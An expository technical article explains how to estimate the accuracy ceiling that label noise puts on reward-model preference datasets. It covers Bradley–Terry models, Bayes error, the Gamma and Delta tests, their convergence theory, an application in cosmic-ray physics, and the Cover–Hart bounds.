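# Estimating the label-noise ceiling of preference and evaluation datasets from near-neighbour disagreement

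## Preference labels, label noise and the best accuracy a model can reach

Reward models score a language model's responses. Developers train and test these models on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Those judgements often conflict, since two people may choose differently between the same responses, and one person may choose differently on another day. No single prediction can match both choices, so even a perfect model will get some comparisons wrong. A dataset's label-noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model can reach given these conflicts. Several methods estimate this ceiling before anyone trains a model, including the Gamma test, which uses conflicting labels on nearly identical inputs.

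### Preference comparisons and reward models

A preference dataset is a set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers collect these comparisons. Annotators typically mark a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no tie. Training ordinarily uses only a binary signal, so developers discard most of this detail, and strong and slight preferences end up with the same label. The preferred response may still be bad, because the annotator only judged it better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

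A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, give the standard recipe: a linear layer turns the model's internal vector for the final token of the text into a single number, the reward. To fit that number to comparisons, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at

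P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Only the gap between them matters. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With a gap of 2 that loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 2.13 if the annotator chose the other one, so a confident score costs a lot when labels on similar pairs conflict.

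Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the formula's assumptions about people. Each response has a fixed utility. An annotator, drawn at random from a population, adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula. On this reading, a label is random only because the annotator is drawn at random, so disagreement between annotators is part of the model.

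Developers use a reward model mainly in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to produce responses that earn higher rewards. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. To check the reward model, they measure its accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher reward to the response the annotator chose. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on pairs.

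The meaning of an accuracy score depends heavily on the test. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which most items set one correct response against three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best of the more than 100 reward models they tested scored 84.1 out of 100. They avoided using human preferences as the standard because these are subjective, and used verifiable answers wherever possible. For example, a program can check whether a response avoids the letter "u", so a model that chooses wrongly on such an item has made a mistake. When the choice is between two decent answers to an open question, there may be no fact about which is better, and a score of 75% could be poor or close to the best a model can reach.

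### Why a developer wants to know the limit in advance

Lambert puts a smaller contract with a preference-data vendor at about $500,000, for perhaps six weeks of weekly deliveries, and large efforts cost millions. Suppose a team has paid for such a dataset and its reward model stalls at 72% accuracy. The model may be too small or badly trained, in which case a larger model or a longer run should help. But it may also have learned everything predictable from the labels, in which case a larger model would waste money and the team should work on the data instead. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists largely different remedies for the two problems, including learning-rate schedules and averaged checkpoints for poor optimisation, and repeated labels and relabelling for irreducible noise. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) note in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*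 that further training or a larger model is unlikely to help when a model is already close to the best achievable performance.

In *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) proposed checking before training whether a target accuracy is realistic, as software engineers do with a feasibility study. Their system, Snoopy, takes a dataset and a target accuracy and reports whether the target looks realistic. If it doesn't, the user can spend the budget on cleaning labels before searching for a better model.

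Plateaus of this kind occur in preference modelling, and their causes can be hard to identify. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons derived from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The loss fell steadily with more data and larger models on tests with deliberately flawed responses, and larger models also improved on tests with well-defined answers. They found no trend on tests of subjective preference. Label noise would produce such a plateau, but Wang and colleagues point to the models becoming more neutral about style as they grew, while some of the subjective tests favour particular styles, such as longer responses. An estimate of the ceiling would help to test the noise explanation, because noise could not be the main cause if the ceiling lay far above the models' scores.

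*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports that removing suspect labels from the training data never improved the classifier's measured performance. One reason was that the suspect apps included hard cases from which the classifier learned. Another was that the test labels came from the same process as the training labels and contained the same errors, so a better model's correct predictions could still be scored as wrong. Cleaning the training labels may help a model approach the accuracy ceiling on a test set, but it doesn't change that ceiling, which depends on the test labels.

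### Label probability, noise variance and Bayes error

Let x be the model's full input for a comparison, here the prompt and the two responses, and let the label be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The label probability p(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator gives x the label 1. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) calls this probability a soft label, in contrast to the hard label, 0 or 1, that a single annotator gives.

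A predictor that knew p(x) exactly would do best by predicting 1 when p(x) is above one half and 0 when it is below. It would still be wrong with probability p(x) or 1 − p(x), whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is the average of that smaller probability over all inputs, and it is the lowest error rate any predictor can reach. The accuracy ceiling is one minus the Bayes error. The noise variance is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which measures how much the label still varies once the input is known.

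| Comparison | p(x) | p(x)(1 − p(x)) | Smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.1375 | 0.225 |

The noise variance is 0.1375, the Bayes error is 0.225 and the accuracy ceiling is 77.5%. The noise variance is the lowest mean squared error that a model outputting probabilities can reach, so subtracting it from one, which gives 86%, does not give the accuracy ceiling. Converting the noise variance to an accuracy ceiling takes further steps and some assumptions about how p(x) varies across the dataset.

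The ceiling is also an average over many labels, so a model can score slightly above it by chance. On a test of 1,000 comparisons with this mix of probabilities, a perfect predictor would usually score between 75% and 80%.

### What "irreducible" is relative to

The Bayes error is a property of the labelling set-up, though people often call it irreducible, which makes it sound like a property of the subject matter. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, defines the label probabilities relative to a population of annotators, a guideline, a context and a set of possible labels. If any of these changes, the ceiling may change too.

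The ceiling depends most directly on the model's inputs. Suppose that, for the comparison in the table with p(x) = 0.5, half of the annotators always want the shorter answer and half always want the longer one. From the text alone, no model can predict the label better than chance. A model that also receives the annotator's earlier choices could predict it every time, which would raise the ceiling for the four comparisons from 77.5% to 90%. The old ceiling would still apply to models that receive only the text, because a model with information from outside the text, as Inoshita says, answers a different question.

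The ceiling also depends on how each label is formed, even when annotators' opinions stay the same. The 77.5% figure applies to a test in which each label comes from one annotator. If three annotators judged every comparison and the majority decided, the comparison with p(x) = 0.7 would get the label 1 about 78% of the time, the one with 0.9 would get it about 97% of the time, and the ceiling would be 81.4%. With a very large panel, the ceiling would approach 87.5%, because only the evenly split comparison would stay unpredictable. A ceiling for single labels therefore does not apply to a benchmark that uses majority votes.

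A mismatch of this sort produced an absurd result in image classification. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, were collected by category and then shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, researchers asked roughly 50 people to classify each shrunken image, and they disagreed more often than the original labels would suggest. Ushio and colleagues point out that the Bayes error estimated from these new judgements is higher than the actual error of a good image model on a two-class version of the original labels, 0.05%. The model had not beaten the limit of what is possible, because the estimate and the test used labels produced by different processes.

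### Why labels conflict

Some labels conflict because an annotator misread the instructions, lost attention or clicked the wrong button. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses the term "annotation error" only for labels given for invalid reasons like these. Annotators would presumably withdraw such labels if they looked again, and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing the mistakes and clarifying the task.

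Careful annotators also split on close calls, where the two responses are about equally good. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT responses so similar in content that it is hard to see what a preference between them would express. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), fifteen listeners judged each pair of clips from four commercial text-to-speech systems. When the researchers divided the listeners at random into two halves, the two majorities agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. On an older collection with more audible defects, agreement was 81%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats it as a real possibility that a person facing a close call has only a weak preference, or none until the question forces one. More careful annotators would not remove this kind of conflict, but collecting fewer near-ties would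 reduce it.

Annotators can also disagree because of stable differences between them, in which case each may be quite certain and would give the same answer next week. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two preference datasets with several annotators per comparison and found diverging preferences in 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these cases and inferred the causes from the texts. Disagreement about the right length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. A case could have several causes. Because the causes were inferred, the figures cannot cleanly separate a lasting taste for short answers from a passing one, but they make it hard to blame most of the conflict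 on carelessness.

The label probability p(x) combines different sources of disagreement. A value of 0.7 may mean that annotators all agree but mislabel 30% of the time, that every annotator is torn, or that a settled minority of 30% disagrees. The noise variance is 0.21 in all three cases, and the accuracy penalty is also the same, but only the settled minority's labels would become predictable if the model knew who was judging. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes the same distinction between random variation and systematic variation that a model could learn.

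### Embeddings, and the problem of a single label

We cannot observe p(x) directly. Sun and colleagues note that in ordinary preference data a response is compared with another only once, so each input has a single label of 0 or 1. That label could occur whether annotators would nearly all agree or would split evenly. One way to estimate p(x) is to look at the labels of nearly identical inputs, which for text requires a measure of similarity.

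Embeddings provide such a distance. An embedding is a vector, often of several hundred or several thousand numbers, that a pre-trained model computes from a text. Texts with similar content tend to get vectors that lie close together, even when they share few words, so the distance between two texts can be measured as the ordinary distance between their vectors. For a preference comparison, one can compute a vector for each response together with the prompt, then join the two vectors or subtract one from the other. However, two solutions to a sum that differ in one wrong digit may have nearly the same embedding, although any annotator who checks the sum will prefer the correct one. Replacing the text with its embedding can raise the Bayes error but cannot lower it, so a ceiling estimated from embeddings may be too low for a model that reads the full text.

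Researchers disagree about how to estimate the ceiling and whether there is only one. Renggli and colleagues, like users of the Gamma test, estimate the noise from near neighbours, assuming that inputs close together have similar label probabilities. Ushio and colleagues use soft labels, which can be obtained without a measure of distance by asking many people about the same input. Others deny that a single ceiling exists, and they can cite Zhang and colleagues in support. If much of the conflict comes from people with settled and opposite tastes, the best reachable accuracy depends on whose preferences the model is supposed to predict.

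## The Gamma test: estimating noise from near neighbours

The Gamma test estimates a dataset's noise variance by comparing the labels of inputs that lie close together. Researchers introduced it in 1995 for building models, such as neural networks, from measurements of physical systems, and for several years the evidence for it was mainly experimental. In *The Gamma Test*, Evans (2002) proved that, under stated conditions, the estimate approaches the true noise variance as the dataset grows. The method requires numerical labels, and 0/1 preference labels can be used.

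### Why close neighbours reveal the noise

Evans writes each output as

y = f(x) + r,

where x is the input, f is an unknown smooth function and r is noise that averages zero. Noise here means anything that a smooth function of x cannot account for. It includes measurement error and the effect of anything missing from x, and also any part of the true relationship that isn't smooth. For a preference dataset, y is the 0/1 label, f(x) is the label probability p(x), and r is the difference between them. If p(x) is 0.7, then r is 0.3 when the annotator prefers the first response and −0.7 otherwise.

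Take two inputs x and x′ with labels y and y′. Half the squared difference between the labels is

½(y′ − y)² = ½[(r′ − r) + (f(x′) − f(x))]².

Because f is continuous, f(x′) − f(x) shrinks to zero as the inputs move together, leaving only ½(r′ − r)². The two noise terms are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero, and (r′ − r)² averages twice the variance of r. The average of ½(r′ − r)² is therefore the noise variance, Var(r).

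For 0/1 labels the squared difference is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The average of half the squared difference is therefore half the rate at which neighbours disagree. For two inputs some distance apart, its expected value is

½[p(x)(1 − p(x)) + p(x′)(1 − p(x′))] + ½(p(x) − p(x′))².

The term in square brackets, once halved, is the average noise variance at the two inputs. The last term is an error that arises because the label probabilities differ. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, the average noise variance is 0.15 and the error is 0.02, so half the disagreement rate comes to 0.17. (For very large samples, the disagreement rate is also the error rate of a classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's label, which Cover and Hart tied to the Bayes error in 1967, as *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) notes.)

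Evans and Jones (2008), in *Non-parametric estimation of residual moments and covariance*, trace the basic idea to John von Neumann, who in 1941 estimated noise from the squared differences between successive observations. That works when the inputs have a natural order, such as time. Inputs with many features have no such order, so one has to search for inputs that are close to each other.

### The Delta test

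The Gamma test grew out of the Delta test, a 1994 method. As Evans describes the Delta test, the user picks a small distance, finds every pair of inputs closer than that distance, and averages half the squared label difference over those pairs. The expected value of this average approaches the noise variance as the distance goes to zero.

Choosing the distance is difficult. A finite dataset has few very close pairs, so if the distance is small, the average is over only a few labels and has a large random error. A larger distance includes more pairs but also larger differences in f. Extrapolating to zero from several distances requires knowing what curve to fit, and Evans saw no obvious formula for how the average should change with distance. Checking every pair also takes time proportional to M² for M inputs.

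Pi and Peterson, who invented the Delta test, give another way to compute the noise variance in *Estimating nonlinear regression errors without doing regression* (2014). They count how often the outputs of close inputs differ by less than some tolerance, then integrate over all tolerances to get the variance. They assume that f is continuous but make no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution, which they say the 1994 version needed.

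Pi and Peterson tested the method on 2,000 points from the Ikeda map, a set of equations that describes light in a laser cavity. Without added noise, the next value of one variable depends exactly on the current values of two. Given both values, the method estimated the noise at 0.0055 of the output's standard deviation, while a linear regression left an error of 0.887. Given only one, the method's estimate rose to 0.819, because the missing input made an exactly predictable series look mostly random. When they added noise equal to 0.042 of the standard deviation and supplied both inputs, the estimate was 0.044.

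### The algorithm

Instead of a fixed distance, the Gamma test uses the order of the neighbours. It has four steps:

1. For each of the M inputs, find the nearest neighbour, the second nearest and so on up to the p-th. Evans gives 10 to 50 as the usual range for p.
2. For each k from 1 to p, compute δ(k), the average squared distance from an input to its k-th neighbour, and γ(k), half the average squared difference between their labels.
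3. Fit a straight line to the p points (δ(k), γ(k)).
4. Return the line's intercept, Γ, as the estimate of the noise variance, along with its slope, A.

Each average covers all M inputs, so even the closest distance has plenty of pairs behind it. And there is now a good reason to fit a particular curve. Over a short distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so the change in f is roughly proportional to the distance and its square is roughly proportional to the squared distance. This gives

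γ(k) ≈ Var(r) + A·δ(k).

If x is a single number and f has a constant slope b, then A is b²/2. With d features, neighbours lie in all directions. On average, only 1/d of the squared distance lies along the direction in which f changes, so A is smaller by a factor of d.

A single line fits only if A is about the same for near and far neighbours. Evans found in simulations that this is often so, except for some inputs that lie on fractal sets. *Laws of large numbers in stochastic geometry with statistical applications* (2007) proves that as the sample grows, A approaches a limit that does not depend on k, provided the inputs fill a bounded region with reasonable density.

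The search for neighbours takes most of the computing time. A kd-tree, a data structure that divides the inputs by region, finds all the neighbours for M points in time proportional to M log M, with a constant that depends on the number of features. On a 500 MHz computer, Evans could run the test on about 1,000 points with about 100 features in a few seconds.

The test takes little compute, so a user can repeat it on larger and larger parts of a dataset to see whether the estimate settles. Evans did this with up to 500 points from a sine curve with a noise variance of 0.075, and the estimate converged to that value. With 100 points, the test gave 0.0795. A neural network trained until its mean squared error reached 0.0786 had learned about as much as the data allowed. Another was trained until its error reached 0.056, well below the noise variance, which means it had begun to memorise the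 noise.

The test can also help to choose features, because leaving out an important one raises the estimated noise, as it did for the laser equations. *Distribution-free tests for lossless feature selection in classification and regression* (2023) uses nearest-neighbour statistics to build formal tests of whether a smaller set of features raises the lowest achievable error.

### A worked example

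Suppose six comparisons have a single numerical feature, with the values 0, 1, 3, 7, 9 and 10, and their labels are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The table lists each comparison's three nearest neighbours, with their labels in brackets.

| Input | Label | Nearest | Second nearest | Third nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (0) | 3 (0) | 7 (1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 (1) | 3 (0) | 7 (1) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 (0) | 0 (1) | 7 (1) |
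| 7 | 1 | 9 (1) | 10 (1) | 3 (0) |
| 9 | 1 | 10 (1) | 7 (1) | 3 (0) |
| 10 | 1 | 9 (1) | 7 (1) | 3 (0) |
| Average squared distance, δ(k) | | 2.00 | 7.33 | 33.67 |
| Labels that differ | | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Half the share that differ, γ(k) | | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.417 |

For the nearest neighbours, the squared distances are 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 1, which average 2. Two of the six labels differ from the neighbour's, so γ(1) is half of 2/6, or 0.167. The least-squares line through the three points has a slope of 0.0084 and an intercept of 0.129. The intercept is the estimated noise variance, and doubling it gives an estimated disagreement rate D of 0.26. Using the nearest neighbours alone would have given a noise variance estimate of 0.167. Extending the line to zero distance removes the part of that estimate attributed to the distance between neighbours.

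Six labels are far too few for a real estimate. If the comparison at 0 had the label 0 instead of 1, the intercept would be −0.07, but a variance cannot be negative. Ordinary least squares does not constrain the intercept to be non-negative, so a negative result on real data usually means that the noise is small compared with the estimation error.

### Conditions and theorems

Evans's proof of convergence requires the function f to be continuous, with bounded first and second derivatives, which rules out jumps and sharp corners. The inputs must be drawn independently from a closed and bounded region without isolated points, so that neighbours keep getting closer as the dataset grows. The noise must have mean zero and finite third and fourth moments, which limits how often extreme values occur. It must also be independent from one data point to the next and independent of x, which makes its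 variance the same everywhere.

Theorem 1.1 is the precise form of the straight-line relation. With a probability that approaches one as M grows,

γ(k) = Var(r) + A·δ(k) + error,

where one part of the error shrinks faster than δ(k) and the other shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√M. Which part matters more depends on the number of features: the 1/√M part dominates with up to four features, and the part tied to distance dominates with five or more.

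Theorem 1.2 shows that the intercept converges to the noise variance if the nearest neighbours stay clearly closer than the p-th neighbours, meaning that δ(1) is at most some fixed fraction of δ(p). If all the distances were nearly equal, the points would bunch at one end of the graph, and many lines would fit them about equally well. Theorem 1.3 guarantees enough spread for convergence whenever the inputs fill a convex region with a smooth, positive density.

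Real inputs often occupy only part of the space that contains them. They may lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, so their intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which they really vary) is lower than the number of features. The theorems do not fully cover this case, but Evans cites experiments in which the test still worked, and suggests that it may need fewer data points when the intrinsic dimension is low. This matters for text embeddings, which have too many dimensions for any dataset to fill.

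When the requirement of constant noise is not met, the test can still estimate the average noise variance over the dataset. Evans gives the example of toxin levels in trout, which vary more among older fish. The average gives more weight to kinds of input that appear more often, and it does not show where the noise is high.

### Categorical data and 0/1 labels

Evans writes in the thesis that "the Gamma test is not directly applicable to problems involving categorical data", which might seem to rule out preference data altogether. The remark comes in a discussion of the conditions on f, which must be a smooth function of numerical inputs. If f itself returned a category, it would have to jump between values and would have no derivative at the jump. Categorical inputs, such as the name of the task, are also a problem because they have no natural distance between them.

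A 0/1 label can satisfy the condition on f, because f is the label probability p(x), which may vary smoothly even though the label jumps between 0 and 1. For example, annotators might prefer the longer response 60% of the time when it is slightly longer and 70% of the time when it is much longer. The jumps are then entirely in r, which stays between −1 and 1 and so has finite moments of every order.

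Preference labels do violate the constant-noise condition, because the variance of r is p(x)(1 − p(x)). If p(x) is continuous, this variance is constant only if p(x) is constant too, which would leave a reward model nothing to learn. So Theorems 1.1 to 1.3, as stated, don't cover any preference dataset with something to learn. In practice this is a gap in the proof more than in the method, because the earlier formula for two 0/1 labels allows the noise to vary. For example, the four comparisons used earlier had a noise variance of 0.1375. In a dataset with equally many near-copies of each, neighbours would disagree at rates of 0.5, 0.42, 0.18 and 0, and half the average of these rates is also 0.1375.

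The remark still applies where p(x) jumps, as it can when two solutions to a sum differ by one wrong digit. Disagreement across such a jump would count as noise even though every annotator is certain. If the labels have three or more unordered categories, numbering them 1, 2, 3 and so on would arbitrarily make a disagreement between 1 and 3 count four times as much as one between 1 and 2. A user can instead run the test on a separate 0/1 label for each category, which adds little computation because the neighbours stay the same.

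### How quickly the estimate improves

A near-neighbour estimate can be wrong because of random variation in the sample, or because of a bias that would remain after averaging over many samples. The bias is the more serious problem because it comes from the distance between neighbours, which shrinks slowly as the sample grows when there are many dimensions.

Liitiäinen, Corona and Lendasse (2007), in *Nearest Neighbor Distributions and Noise Variance Estimation*, worked out how slowly the bias shrinks as data is added, for a version of the Delta test that uses only each input's nearest neighbour. With M inputs in d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is of order M^(−1/d). The bias depends on the squared distance, so it is at most of order M^(−2/d), and they showed that a simple linear function can produce a bias this large. At this rate, halving the bias takes twice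 as much data in two dimensions and 32 times as much in ten.

The Gamma test should be less biased than the Delta test because its fitted line removes the error proportional to squared distance. Liitiäinen and colleagues conjectured that the remaining bias is at most of order M^(−3/d), in which case halving it in ten dimensions would take about ten times as much data. Their simulations agreed with this. For a linear function of three features, the Gamma test's bias was about a tenth of the Delta test's. For a more curved function of five features with a noise variance of 0.1, the Delta test's bias with 5,000 points was more than half that variance. The Gamma test's bias was much smaller and fell roughly in line with M^(−3/5).

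They left the proof as an open problem. *Laws of large numbers in stochastic geometry with statistical applications* gives a partial result for a version of the test that uses only two neighbours and theoretical values for their average distances. Its estimate stays accurate even if the noise variance shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/d), which would be impossible if a bias of that order remained. However, this does not show how fast the rest of the bias disappears, so the M^(−3/d) rate is best treated as unproved.

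Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2018), in *A nearest neighbor estimate of the residual variance*, split the data into two halves of n points each. For each point in one half, they find the nearest neighbour in the other half and multiply the two labels, then average the products. If the paired inputs are close, this average estimates the mean of f(x)², and subtracting it from the mean of y² gives the noise variance. They prove that the variance of the average product from sample to sample is at most 9L⁴/n, where L is a limit on the size of the labels, regardless of the number of dimensions.

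If preference labels are coded as −½ and ½, the estimate equals half the rate at which labels differ from their nearest neighbours' labels. This coding leaves the noise variance unchanged and gives L = ½, so the estimate's standard deviation is at most 0.75/√n, or 0.0075 for n = 10,000, whatever the embedding's dimension. The theorem requires only bounded labels and inputs with a density, so it covers 0/1 labels and noise that varies with x. It applies to this one-neighbour estimate, not to the intercept of the Gamma test's line.

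Devroye and colleagues also state that the estimate eventually converges for any distribution with a finite average of y², even if f is not continuous. How soon it converges depends on how smooth f is. If f is smooth and the density is bounded away from zero, the bias is of order n^(−2/d) and may exceed the random error above four dimensions. They regard this dependence on dimension as inevitable unless one assumes more about f. In high dimensions the estimate can mislead a user, because it will barely change from one sample to the next and may still be far from the truth. A narrow confidence interval from resampling the data would not reveal this error.

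Evans and Jones proposed a similar estimator, the average of the product (y − y′)(y − y″), where y′ and y″ are the labels of the two nearest neighbours. For 0/1 labels, this average is the share of comparisons that disagree with both neighbours, which is one in six in the worked example. In a test with 1,000 points, the estimated noise variance was 1.011, and the variance of the added noise was 1.005. Extrapolating from a line fitted to products from more distant neighbours, as in the Gamma test, brought no significant advantage.

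### A recent use in cosmic-ray physics

A good recent demonstration of the Gamma test comes from cosmic-ray physics, where models can stop improving just as reward models do. When a cosmic ray hits the atmosphere, it sets off a shower of particles, and physicists estimate the ray's energy from the particles that reach detectors on the ground. Standard software reduces the signals from hundreds of detector stations to a few fitted numbers, and researchers train models on those numbers. Ashiya and Malik (2026), in *Is the learner or the summary the limit?*, used the Gamma test to find out whether models that had stopped improving were too weak or had already extracted all the information in those numbers.

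They report a "floor", the lowest root-mean-square error that any model could reach from the given inputs, which equals the square root of the noise variance. They illustrate it with an artificial problem that has two features and noise with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the true floor is known. The Gamma test gave 0.300, and 95% of repeated estimates fell between 0.297 and 0.304. With 64,000 training examples, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, reached an error of 0.307, while linear regression reached only 0.523. Both models had stopped improving with more data, and their learning curves alone could not show that gradient boosting was near the floor and linear regression was far above it.

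Ashiya and Malik ran a control before each real use of the Gamma test. They kept the real inputs but replaced the energies with a smooth function of three features plus noise of a known size. If the test failed to recover that noise to within 10%, they stopped the analysis. The control can detect failures caused by how the real inputs are distributed, but it can't show whether the real energies depend smoothly on those inputs, because the replacement function is smooth by construction. They also took neighbours only from different showers, because their data contained several copies of each shower with the same energy, and counting those as neighbours would have made the noise estimate too low. A preference dataset would need a similar rule if it contained near-copies of a comparison from the same annotator.

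The main test used simulated data for KASCADE, an array of 252 detector stations, with nine features and up to 300,000 events in each tenfold range of energy. Below 10^16 electronvolts, gradient boosting came within 0.6% of the estimated floor at the standard settings. Ashiya and Malik then varied the number of neighbours, the scaling of the features and the measure of distance, and the gap never exceeded 2.2%. The result held for three models of particle physics. A neural network, which is a quite different method, scored within 1.7% of gradient boosting. A larger model trained on the same features could therefore gain only about 2%.

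Better inputs could reduce the error much more. Replacing the estimated particle counts with the true ones, which only a simulation can supply, removed 70–72% of the error variance at energies below 10^15 electronvolts. This supports the estimate's practical implication that the models had used all the information in their inputs, even though much error remained.

Ashiya and Malik also tested the estimate on data like theirs by generating new energies with a realistic pattern and a known floor. Below 10^16 electronvolts, the estimate was 0.1–0.6% too high. Its 95% intervals were less reliable, containing the true floor in only 60–95% of repetitions, depending on the dataset, and an attempt to recalibrate them failed on noise levels not used in the calibration. At the highest energies, where each simulation had fewer than 8,000 events, gradient boosting's error was 17–25% above the estimated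 floor. They declined to interpret this gap because both the models and the estimate had too little data.

A separate benchmark with 170,000 artificial examples tested the effect of dimension. The estimated floor was within 0.5% of the truth for one to six dimensions and 1.9% too low for eight. The method failed on a measurement with 32 numbers, where it estimated a floor of 0.390 and the true floor was 0.312. A small neural network reached 0.318 on the same data, far below the estimated floor. The floor is the square root of the noise variance, so overestimating it by 25% means overestimating the variance by 56%. Ashiya and Malik therefore applied the Gamma test only to summaries of at most nine features, and never to the raw detector signals.

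## Turning a noise estimate into an accuracy ceiling

The Gamma test returns a noise variance, but developers judge reward models by accuracy. Doubling the variance gives the disagreement rate D exactly, but the accuracy ceiling can only be narrowed to a range, because datasets with the same D can have different ceilings. The range would remain even if a developer knew D exactly, so it isn't caused by sampling error.

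### From noise variance to disagreement rate

Suppose two annotators independently label the same input x, and each gives the label 1 with probability p(x). The chance that the first chooses 1 and the second chooses 0 is p(x)(1 − p(x)), and the reverse case is equally likely. The two labels therefore differ with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)). Averaged over all inputs, this gives

D = 2 × the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) = 2 × the noise variance.

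The Gamma test's intercept therefore estimates D/2. An intercept of 0.135, for example, means D is 0.27, so two annotators would disagree on 27% of comparisons. Since p(x)(1 − p(x)) never exceeds 0.25, D cannot exceed 0.5, and an intercept above 0.25 must come from estimation error.

*On the Cover-Hart Inequality* (Gneiting, 2012) describes the relation as a game between two forecasters. Bob sees one earlier label before he predicts the next one, and Alice can see as many as she likes. If they predict probabilities and are scored by squared error, Bob's average loss is exactly twice Alice's. For 0/1 labels, Bob's loss is D and Alice's is the noise variance. If each prediction counts only as right or wrong, Bob's error rate is still D, but Alice's is the Bayes error. Gneiting's inequality only places the Bayes error between D/2 and D, though a slightly longer argument raises the lower limit.

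### Deriving the range

Let m(x) be the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), which is the probability that an annotator chooses the less popular response. The Bayes error is the average of m, and D is the average of 2m(1 − m). The task is to find the largest and smallest possible average of m for a given D.

Because m is at most one half, 1 − m is at least one half, so 2m(1 − m) is at least m for every input. D is therefore at least as large as the Bayes error, and the accuracy ceiling is at least 1 − D, which is the bottom of the range.

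For the top, note that the graph of m(1 − m) bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a function is at most its value at the average of m. If E is the Bayes error, then D ≤ 2E(1 − E). Solving this for E gives a Bayes error of at least (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2. Together, the two results are

1 − D ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2D))/2.

With D = 0.27, the square root is √0.46, or 0.678, and the ceiling lies between 73.0% and 83.9%. A reward model that had stalled at 72% would be below the whole range, so a better model could gain at least one percentage point and perhaps twelve. A model that had stalled at 78% might already be at the ceiling or might be almost six points below it, and we could not tell which from D alone.

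The four comparisons in the first section had a noise variance of 0.1375, so D is 0.275 and the range is 72.5% to 83.5%. Their actual ceiling was 77.5%, close to the middle.

The range shrinks to a single value at D = 0, where the ceiling is 100%, and at D = 0.5, where it is 50%. It is widest at D = 0.375, where it runs from 62.5% to 75%. Errors in estimating D shift both ends of the range. Near D = 0.27, overestimating D by 0.01 lowers the bottom by one percentage point and the top by about 0.7 points.

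### Which datasets sit at each end

The ceiling equals 1 − D only if 2m(1 − m) equals m for every comparison, which requires m to be either zero or one half. In such a dataset, annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on each comparison. Two annotators disagree on half of the evenly split comparisons, so these must make up 54% of the dataset for D to be 0.27. The best predictor gets every unanimous comparison right and half of the evenly split ones wrong, so its accuracy is 73.0%.

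The top of the range requires m, the chance of the less popular choice, to be the same for every comparison. With D = 0.27, m is then 16.1%, so a predictor that always names the more popular response is right 83.9% of the time.

Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same D. If annotators judge clear-cut comparisons but click the wrong button at a steady rate, the ceiling is at the top of the range. If careful annotators agree on the clear cases and split evenly on near-ties, it is at the bottom. In the Bradley–Terry model, every comparison in the first case would have a reward gap of 1.65, while the gaps in the second would be either zero or extremely large. Ordinary preference data presumably contain many intermediate gaps, so the true ceiling probably lies some way inside the range.

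### The Cover–Hart inequality

Cover and Hart published the relation between D and the Bayes error in 1967 as a result about the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar example. Chen and Shah (2018) recount in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* that Fix and Hodges had studied such rules in unpublished reports of 1951 and 1952. In 1966 Hart asked Cover whether the rule had any good theoretical properties.

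Cover and Hart used the Bayes error E, the error rate of the best possible classifier, to limit the error of the nearest-neighbour rule. The rule's error rate approaches the near-neighbour disagreement rate D as the dataset grows. Because D ≤ 2E(1 − E), the rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier when there is enough data. To estimate a ceiling, one works in the other direction, measuring D and solving for E.

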